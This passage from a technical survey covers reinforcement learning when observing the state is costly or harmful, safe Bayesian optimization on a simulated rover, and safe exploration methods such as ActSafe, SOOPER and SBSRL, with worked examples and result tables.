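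Nam and colleagues' main algorithm, Observe-then-Plan, observes the state at every step for a fixed number of episodes to learn how actions change it. It then uses this to plan both which actions to take and when to observe. They prove that this produces a nearly optimal plan after a number of episodes proportional to S⁵A²H⁵/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the rewards. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the permitted loss.

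They tested it on a simulated sepsis patient with 720 states, eight treatment combinations and five-step episodes. With ε set to 0.1 and each treatment combination counted twice, once with an observation of the state and once without, the formula gives about 10²³ episodes. They used 1,000 episodes for learning. The table shows the average payoff after 2,000 episodes.

| Method | Look costs 0.05 | Look costs 0.1 |
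|---|---|---|
| Observe-then-Plan | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Learns and plans at the same time | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| General method for hidden states | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always looks | 0.638 | 0.492 |

Any plan that keeps the patient alive but in hospital for all five steps earns 0.693, and only Observe-then-Plan earned more. The results come from three runs per method, and the slightly higher payoff at the higher cost is within the margin of error. Observe-then-Plan earned less during the first 1,000 episodes than the methods that planned from the start, so a project with only 1,000 episodes would have done better with one of those. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that exploring this way on real patients may be unethical and suggest learning from existing records instead.

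### How often to look at a changing state

Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, which switches to the other with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each condition has its own drug. The agent earns a reward of 1 for giving the matching drug and 0 for giving the other. A test shows the current condition but reduces the reward by 0.2. As in *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), the agent collects its reward without seeing it, since otherwise the reward would reveal the condition without a test.

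Let c be the agent's confidence, the probability of the condition it considers more likely. It expects to earn c without a test and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with one, so a myopic agent tests when c is below 0.8. Without a test, its confidence at the next step is

0.9c + 0.1(1 − c).

After a test, confidence therefore falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.82, then 0.756, and the myopic agent tests at every third step.

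| Agent tests | Average payoff per step |
|---|---|
| every step | 0.80 |
| every second step | 0.85 |
| every third step | 0.84 |
| every fourth step | 0.82 |
| never | 0.50 |

Testing every second step is slightly better, because a test also improves the agent's confidence in the steps that follow, a benefit the myopic rule leaves out.

The last step is an exception. Suppose the agent's confidence is 0.82 with two steps left. If it tests now, it expects to earn 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If it waits, it expects at most 0.82 now and 0.8 with a test at the last step, a total of 1.62, so it should test now. With the same confidence and one step left, it should not test, because it expects 0.82 without the test and 0.8 with it. The agent should test if its confidence is below about 0.89 with two steps left, or below 0.8 with one.

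Earlier in the mission, the time left hardly affects the value of a test. The extra confidence from a test shrinks by a fifth at every step, so only about 11% of it remains after ten steps, and a test with 100 steps left is worth little more than one with 20 left. Certified ground, by contrast, stays certified and remains useful until the end, so the value of certifying it depends on how many steps are left. The same would be true of a test if the patient's condition never changed, because a single test would serve for all the remaining steps.

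Now suppose the wrong drug is dangerous, and the agent may accept a risk of at most 5% at any step. One step after a test the risk is 10%, so the agent must either test at every step, for an average payoff of 0.8, or do something harmless, such as giving neither drug. It should give neither drug only if that earns more than 0.8. If that earns 0.3, for example, the agent should keep testing.

The agent could test less often if the condition changed more slowly. With a 2% chance of switching at each step, the agent's confidence falls to 0.98, 0.961 and then 0.942, so the safety limit requires a test every third step. Without the limit, the myopic rule would wait 13 steps. Under the limit, the cost of a test affects only whether treating the patient is worthwhile at all, not how often the agent tests.

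### Choosing the action first

With thousands of states instead of two conditions, planning over every possible belief is again impractical. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, simplify the problem by choosing the action before deciding whether to look:

1. The agent works out in advance how valuable each action would be in each state if it could always see the state for free.
2. At each step, it averages these values over its current belief and picks the action with the highest average.
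3. It predicts its belief after that action.
4. It compares the value of choosing the next action separately for each possible state with the value of the best single action for the whole belief. If the difference is greater than the cost of a look, it looks.

Act-then-measure assumes that the agent knows its possible states, that a look is exact and complete, and that looking doesn't change anything. If the agent also knows how its actions change the state and carries out step 4 exactly, its total loss compared with the best plan is at most the cost of one look at every step. With a cost of 0.2 per look and 100 steps without discounting, that limit is 20. The proof compares the method with an agent that looks at every step, which earns as much as the best agent could with free looks, minus the cost of looking. Act-then-measure does at least as well as that agent.

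The loss can be that large. Suppose a rover can drive along a ridge, where the same action is right everywhere, or through a valley, where the reward is slightly higher but the right action depends on the rover's exact position. Act-then-measure chooses the valley because it calculates the value of both routes as if the rover would know its position without measuring it. The rover may then have to measure its position at every step, and each measurement reduces its total reward.

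In the example with the patient, the drugs don't affect which condition comes next, so this mistake can't happen. But to save computing time, Krale and colleagues suggest using the values from step 1 in step 4 as well. The agent then tests only when its confidence is below 0.8, as the myopic agent does. They expect this shortcut to cause too many observations, but in this example it causes too few.

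They also built a learning version and tested it on a task where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent can claim its reward without looking, which earns 0.8 on average, or look first and start again if the attempt failed. The second option takes 1.25 looks on average, so if each look costs c, it earns 1 − 1.25c, which is more than 0.8 when c is below 0.16. At a cost of 0.05, the learning agent earned 0.93 to 0.94, close to the optimum. At higher costs, it sometimes stopped looking even though looking was still worthwhile.

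On a four-by-four grid with holes, observing was useful only when the agent didn't know where it was and could act on what it learned. Reaching the goal earned 1, and each observation reduced the reward by 0.05. When every move went as planned, all the methods earned 1 without observing. When the agent moved in the intended direction only a third of the time, none of them earned more than 0.04. When it always moved in the right direction but went one or two squares with equal probability, act-then-measure earned 0.75 with 2.65 observations per episode, or 0.65 with extra simulated training. Observe-then-Plan earned 0.40 without observing.

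*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) introduces the fourth method in this test, which earned 0.41. The method gradually replaces observations with the agent's predictions. Krale and colleagues show that it always ends up never observing the state, even where observing is worthwhile. It updates its estimates for acting with and without an observation in the same way, except that it subtracts the observation cost from the estimate for acting with one, so observing always seems worse.

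Ryabchenko and Mou, in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, also found that the value of frequent observations depends on the task. In their model, each action has some probability of revealing the state, and the agent commits to a sequence of actions to follow until the state is next revealed. Frequent observations helped an agent that had to hold its position in a current. When the agent had to swim a long way against the current, rare observations led it to commit to longer sequences and explore faster.

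### When the model is uncertain

A rover's model may specify only that its wheels slip on 10% to 40% of moves. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) adapts act-then-measure to models that give such a range for each probability. The agent plans for the worst values within the ranges, and those values may change from step to step. Each measurement again reveals the full state without error.

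The worst case depends on whether the agent observes the state. Suppose it will end up in one of two states, where the right action earns 0.8 in one and 1 in the other, and the wrong action earns nothing. If the agent looks, the worst it can earn is 0.8, before subtracting the cost of looking. If it doesn't look, the worst case is a mix of the two states in which either action earns only 0.44 on average. Looking is therefore worth about 0.36.

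But planning for the worst case can also keep an agent from making a useful observation when its model is very uncertain. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 if the agent is lucky and −1 if it is unlucky, while a safe action gives 0. Looking first reveals whether the agent will be lucky, but reduces the reward by 0.2. If the chance of being unlucky could be as high as 90%, the expected reward from looking is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 in the worst case, so the agent takes the safe action without looking. If the true chance is 50%, looking would have given an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

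To correct this, Krale and colleagues keep the cautious choice of actions but allow extra observations whenever these would be worth their cost under a less pessimistic model. This adds at most one observation per step. In a simulated maze, the change improved results when the real environment was much more favorable than the planner had assumed, and made them slightly worse when it wasn't. In a drone task with 39,204 states, it made no significant difference. All the robust methods reached the goal in that task more often than a simpler planner that used fixed worst-case probabilities, but they also observed more often, and the simpler planner scored slightly better once the cost of observing was subtracted.

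### When looking does harm

In the problems described so far, each observation has a fixed cost and doesn't affect the state. Gao and colleagues study observations that make later states worse. Their example is a health app that relies on asking users how they feel, but annoys them if it asks too often.

In their model, part of the state is always visible and part is hidden. At each step, the agent sees the visible part and may also get a clue about the hidden part. It then decides whether to look, which reveals the hidden part exactly, and chooses an action. Both the look and the action influence the next state. The reward depends on that next state, so the agent may not see the reward either. Looking carries no immediate penalty and can lower the reward only through its effect on later states.

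Let V₁(u) be the most the agent can expect to earn if it has just looked and the hidden state is u. Let V₀(u) be the same amount if it somehow knew u without looking, and V₀(b) the amount if it has only its belief b. The advantage of looking is then

E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b).

The average of V₁(u) − V₀(u) is the effect of the look itself on the future, which is negative if looking does harm. The rest of the gain from looking is the value of information. The agent should look when the information is worth more than the harm.

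When a test does lasting harm, testing later does less total harm because fewer steps remain. Suppose each test in the patient example has no fixed penalty but permanently lowers the reward by 0.005 per step. With 100 steps left, a test lowers the total reward by about 0.5, and the agent should test roughly every fourth step. With ten steps left, a test lowers it by about 0.05, and the agent should test at every step. A test on the last step does no harm. With a fixed penalty, by contrast, the agent had the least reason to test on the last step.

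Learning to act well when part of the state is hidden can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon. Gao and colleagues prove that the number grows only polynomially if the agent can always choose to look and the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof also requires the reward to depend only on the visible part of the state, so it doesn't cover the paper's own test, where the reward is hidden and the states are continuous.

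That test used a simulation of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to be more active. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active, and whether to suggest a walk. Commitment is both the hidden state and the reward. Even without a survey, the agent sees how many times the user was active unprompted, which is a clue to their commitment. Surveys and suggestions both reduce the user's engagement, which lowers commitment.

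The agent keeps 50 guesses about the history of the hidden state and gives more weight to those that fit the data. A survey replaces all guesses about the current state with the true state. The agent uses its guesses to estimate how much it would earn with and without a survey, and it learns how much harm surveys do from what happens after them.

The simulation had 42 users, modeled on participants in an earlier study, and Gao and colleagues repeated each test 50 times. That study had not used these surveys, so they set the amount of harm by hand. The weaker harm lowered the next day's commitment by about 1% of its random variation, measured as a standard deviation, and the stronger harm by about 4%. (The paper's text swaps the names of the two levels, so the table follows its figure.)

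| Harm from surveys | Best method |
|---|---|
| None | always ask, with the learning agent close behind |
| Weaker | the learning agent, if commitment strongly affects whether a suggestion helps; otherwise never ask |
| Stronger | never ask, though the learning agent's reward grew faster later on |

The learning agent sent fewer surveys when they did more harm, and more surveys when the choice of action depended more on commitment. It learned how commitment changes almost as accurately as an agent that asked every day, while an agent that never asked did much worse. A few surveys were therefore enough to learn this, and the rest showed the user's current state. When Gao and colleagues removed the free clue, the agent that never asked earned much less.

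The learning agent also generally did better than act-then-measure. That comparison is somewhat unfair because act-then-measure assumes a finite set of states and a fixed penalty for each observation, so Gao and colleagues had to divide the continuous states into 64 groups and choose the penalty by trial and error.

### Adding a hard safety limit

None of these methods for deciding when to observe includes a hard safety limit. Falling into a hole in the grid test only ends the episode with no reward, and the sepsis simulator treats a patient's death the same way. An agent can cause many such failures while it learns. Planning for the worst-case model protects the average reward, but a plan with a good average can still enter an unsafe state.

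Recent work on safe exploration tends to leave out the choice of whether to observe the state at a cost. Murali and colleagues require every state to be safe but assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so it never has to check its position. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected cost of every episode, including those used for learning, but lets the agent observe all its states for free. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) considers an agent that sees only part of its state and must avoid a given set of unsafe states, but the agent can't choose to observe more at a cost.

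A designer could combine the two by requiring that every position the rover might be in is certified. Suppose the rover drives along a certified corridor five patches wide. Each step may push it one patch to either side, and it can steer one patch back. If it steers towards the middle after each look, it is guaranteed to stay inside the corridor for two steps but not for three, so it has to look every second step. In a corridor three patches wide, it has to look at every step.

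Certifying ground as safe can therefore reduce the number of looks the rover needs, even if it never collects anything there. If each look reduces the reward by 0.2, widening the corridor from three patches to five saves 6 units of reward on a 60-step drive, but only 1 unit on a 10-step drive.

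## Checking a plan: accumulated risk, wrong models and fair tests

A plan can respect its safety limit at every step and still be very likely to fail. Suppose a rover enters 50 new patches during its mission and accepts a 5% risk at each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe entry is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Only first entries count, because the ground doesn't change and a patch that was safe on the first visit is safe on the second.

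### Dividing the risk

To keep the whole mission's risk of failure to 5%, the designer can allow each of the 50 entries a 0.1% risk. This always works, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate then has to clear the threshold by 3.09 standard errors instead of 1.64. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings, so each entry needs about (3.09/1.64)² ≈ 3.5 times as many readings. A mission that needed 200 readings now needs about 700.

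A rover with less time left can enter fewer new patches, so it can allow more risk at each. With ten entries, the risk limit is 0.5% per entry, which requires a margin of 2.58 standard errors and about 2.5 times as many readings as the 5% rule.

The shares of risk don't have to be equal. Suppose one of the 50 patches is far away and slow to measure. The designer can give it half the total risk, which cuts the readings it needs by 60% compared with an equal share. The other 49 patches share the remaining 2.5% and need about 13% more readings each.

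Equal division is also cautious because, on smooth ground, a terrain model that is too optimistic about one patch is probably too optimistic about its neighbors. If two patches each have a 5% risk and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 6.8%, compared with 9.75% if the errors were independent. If the errors on all 50 patches were identical, each patch could have a 5% risk and the total would still be 5%. A designer can account for correlated errors by drawing many whole maps from the Gaussian process and choosing a margin at which the plan fails on at most 5% of them. The actual risk may exceed 5% if the Gaussian process models the terrain poorly.

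### The confidence factor in theory and in practice

Turchetta and colleagues describe the same problem as a "probability budget" that shrinks with every step beyond known ground. To avoid being too cautious, they fixed β at 2, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. √β is then 1.41, so a patch that just clears the threshold has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe. Fifty such patches with independent errors would almost certainly include at least one that is unsafe.

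SafeMDP nevertheless had no accident in its Mars experiment. Most of the moves it certified probably cleared the threshold by much more than the minimum, and their errors were correlated. The threshold was also 25°, while the rover can climb 30°, so a small error would have done no damage.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that it knew of used such a shortcut, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4 that multiplies the standard deviation directly. The theorems need a larger factor. The paper derives a modern one from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. If the model assumes the right amount of noise, the factor is

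B + √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is the smoothness limit and δ the permitted chance of failure, both from SafeMDP's theorem. λ is the noise variance, and K contains the kernel's value for each pair of measured places. The term ln det(I + K/λ) is twice the information gained from the readings. With B = 1, five units of information and δ = 5%, the factor is 1 + √(10 + 6) = 5.

| Standard deviations to each side | Source | Chance that a patch exactly at the margin is unsafe |
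|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | SafeMDP's experiments | 7.9% |
| 2 | other implementations | 2.3% |
| 3 | other implementations | 0.13% |
| 4 | other implementations | 0.003% |
| 5 | modern bound, example above | at most 5% for all patches and steps together |
| about 1,200 | SafeMDP's theorem | at most 5% for all patches and steps together |

The 2017 bound that Wachi and Sui use gave a factor of only 1.3 for similar numbers, but it requires a model that assumes a noise variance of at least 1. SafeMDP's simulated sensor had a noise variance of about 0.006. Assuming so much more noise makes the model's standard deviations larger, so the two factors are not comparable.

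Going from 1.41 to 5 standard deviations takes about 12 times as many readings at an isolated patch, but the guarantee then covers the whole run and any map that fits the assumptions. The percentages for the constants apply to one patch at one time and are averaged over all the maps possible under the model, so the risk on a particular map can be much higher.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. With a factor of 2, the true function left its confidence interval at one or more inputs in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the interval must have failed rarely for some functions and very often for others. The paper then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function.

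| Factor used | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Modern bound with the correct B of 10 | 0 |
| Modern bound with B set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 1%, at most about 100 runs should have failed. The last row shows that a sound formula doesn't help if the designer gives it the wrong smoothness.

### When the smoothness setting is wrong

The designer sets the smoothness assumptions by choosing a kernel and a limit B on the function's norm, which measures how much the function varies relative to that kernel.

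In the row of five patches, correlation falls as 0.9^d. If the designer wrongly sets it to 0.99^d, the model's uncertainty about the other patches is much too low after the exact reading of 14 at state 1.

| State | Lower bound with 0.9 | Lower bound with 0.99 | Risk according to the wrong model | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 8.0 | below 0.001% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.06% | 16% |

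The threshold is 5, so the wrong model certifies both patches after a single reading. Increasing √β from 2 to 3 would not prevent this, because the lower bound at state 4 would still be 5.3.

The error shows up in the data. The rover's reading at state 2 should fall more than two predicted standard deviations from the prediction about 5% of the time, but with the wrong setting it does so about 52% of the time. The rover should therefore record its prediction before each reading and compare the two afterwards, ideally before driving on to state 4.

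The norm offers another check. Suppose the reading at state 2 equals the orbital estimate of 12, so the deviation from the orbital map drops from 2° to zero in one step. The smoothest function through the two readings has a norm of 0.92 under the correct kernel. Under the wrong kernel its norm is 2.8, because that kernel treats such a quick change as very unusual. With exact readings, the true function's norm under the wrong kernel can't be lower than 2.8, so a designer who had set B to 1 would know something was wrong. A third sign is a new confidence interval that doesn't overlap an older one for the same patch, since at least one of them must be wrong.

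A lack of warnings proves little, because the rover takes all its readings on safe ground, which may be smoother than the ground beyond it. A crater wall between two patches does not show up in the data until the rover measures close to it.

Researchers have no established method for choosing these settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safety depends heavily on them and that it is often unclear how to determine them for a truly unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as they rely on a numerical limit on the norm. Newer methods such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* still assume that the designer knows the norm.

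Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm bound B from the data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the highest as B. Their theorem requires at least 130 random functions to give, with 99% confidence, a 95% chance that B is high enough. If the confidence intervals also hold with probability 95%, the whole run is safe with probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as those of the random functions. If the real terrain has a cliff and the random functions have none, B will be too low. The designer therefore has to choose a realistic range of random functions instead of guessing the norm.

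Another approach removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. LoSBO, the algorithm proposed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, certifies a decision x if

y − E − L · d ≥ h,

where y is a reading taken a distance d away, E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the steepest possible change per unit of distance. If E and L are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, whatever the kernel, norm or confidence factor. The Gaussian process only helps to choose the next reading, so the designer can adjust it freely. Engineers can also judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm. But LoSBO has no proof that it explores everything it safely could, and like the older rule based on L, it would keep the rover on state 1 in the row of five.

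Outside safe exploration, some methods adapt the kernel as they run. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes one method that gradually assumes less smoothness and tends to explore too much, and another that keeps several candidate models. Such methods may try unsafe decisions while they adapt. A rover could use the second method more cautiously by entering a patch only if every candidate model certifies it. With 0.9 and 0.99 as candidates for the row of five, it could enter state 2 but not states 3 and 4.

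### Testing a planner with limited time

A fair test runs the planner separately for each of several time budgets and gives it that budget as an input. Cutting one long run short is not enough, because it shows only what an agent planning for 1,000 steps had achieved after 100.

Two other agents put the results in context. One never explores and the other knows the map from the start. The planner's score is

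(planner's reward − reward without exploring) / (reward with the map − reward without exploring).

For the hillside with the perfect four-step scan, an agent that always scans does as follows.

| Steps available | Never explores | Always scans | Knows the map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 10.8 | −50% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 16.2 | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 28.8 | 36 | 55% |
| 100 | 100 | 172.8 | 180 | 91% |

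A test with only 100 steps would make this agent look excellent. A planner that accounts for the time left would match it with nine or more steps and score zero with six.

The budget has to include travel, computing and any data the agent collects beforehand. If choosing a reading takes as long as driving two steps, and taking it takes as long as driving one, a budget of 100 steps allows only 33 readings, even without travel.

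Violations should be reported per run, because small risks per step accumulate. If one step in 1,000 is unsafe and such steps occur independently, 39% of 500-step missions will include at least one. A few clean runs are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, five runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and 25 with a rate as high as 11%. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than 5% of missions fail takes 59 runs, all without a violation.

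The test should also include terrain rougher than the planner assumes. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) similarly repeats its antenna-tuning tests with a kernel whose correlations extend four times as far.

### ActSafe

Recent methods for larger systems choose whole policies instead of patches and limit the expected total cost of an episode, which is a weaker requirement than a limit at every step. With a limit of 25, a policy is acceptable even if its cost is zero in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

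*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of how the system moves and estimates the model's uncertainty. For a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty among those that stay within the cost limit even under the worst plausible model. After that it seeks reward. If the system is smooth enough and the agent starts with some safe policies, then with high probability every episode's expected cost stays within the limit, and the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can safely reach. The bound on the number of exploration episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

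With Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, though it ended with less reward than two less cautious methods. For robots that see through a camera, the researchers used neural networks and set the amount of caution by hand. ActSafe broke the cost limit much less often than the other methods, but only after 200,000 warm-up steps in which safety didn't count. The warm-up was 4% of the 5 million training steps, but a rover with 100 steps per mission would need 2,000 missions to complete it.

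Safety limits can even shorten exploration. On a version of the cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million exploration steps, while a method without safety limits needed 1.25 million because it had more situations to explore.

The time left doesn't affect ActSafe's decisions. The designer fixes the length of the exploration phase in advance, and an agent that runs out of episodes before the phase ends never seeks reward.

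### Exploring with a safe fallback policy

SOOPER, the method from Wendl and colleagues, relies on a conservative fallback policy to stay within its safety budget. The guarantee requires that, from every state, this policy incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy would. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. The bound on total lost reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from a term for how hard the system is to learn. Ignoring that term, running four times as many episodes halves the bound on average loss per episode.

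SOOPER's tests include one of the two comparison agents, the one that never explores, because they measure improvement over the reward from the fallback policy alone. In one test, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on 2 million recorded steps, which shows how much data such a policy can require. SOOPER's results, including the doubled reward on the race car, come from five runs of each experiment. Wendl and colleagues generally estimated costs by averaging over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit.

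SOOPER tracks how much of its safety budget remains, but not how much time remains. It discounts future rewards, and the number of episodes appears only in the theorem and on the axes of the learning curves.

### Checking safety on sampled models

SBSRL, the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a finite set of sampled models. It draws them before learning starts and corrects them as data come in. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost stays below the limit by a margin in every sampled model. With enough samples, at least one is close to the real system, and all episodes meet the cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

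"Enough" can be a very large number. The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of variables that describe the system and φ is larger when the closest sample has to be more accurate. With δ = 5%, B = 3 and φ = 5, one variable takes about 40,000 samples and two take about 530 million. The experiments used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks, so their safety record is evidence for a shortcut and not for the theorem.

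That record is good. With Gaussian processes, two of the three ways of drawing samples led to no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and the third led to small violations on the cart task. The neural network version stayed safe in all 25 runs of each simulated experiment. On the same kind of race car that SOOPER drove, it first learned from 25,000 steps recorded on the real car, then improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit for 75 episodes in each of three runs. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

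| Method | Exploration ends | Does the time left affect decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | after a fixed number of episodes | no |
| SOOPER | gradually, as uncertainty falls | no |
| SBSRL | when no safe policy would reveal enough | no |

SBSRL comes closest to a usable stopping rule, because it explores only when the most rewarding policy wouldn't provide enough information. How much information is enough depends on the length of an episode and the accuracy the designer wants, but not on how many episodes remain. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached good performance sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes.

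Designers could add the deadline to each method themselves. Suppose exploration takes five episodes that yield no reward, and raises the reward from 1 to 1.2 per episode afterwards. By the break-even formula, exploring increases total reward only if more than 5 × (1 + 1/0.2) = 30 episodes are left. With fewer, an ActSafe designer should skip the exploration phase, and a SOOPER designer should remove the bonus for uncertainty. In SBSRL, the designer can set the required amount of information close to zero, so that the agent just seeks reward. The safety theorem still applies, because it allows any positive requirement in each episode. The agent loses the guarantee of a nearly optimal final policy, but it would have had little time to use that policy.
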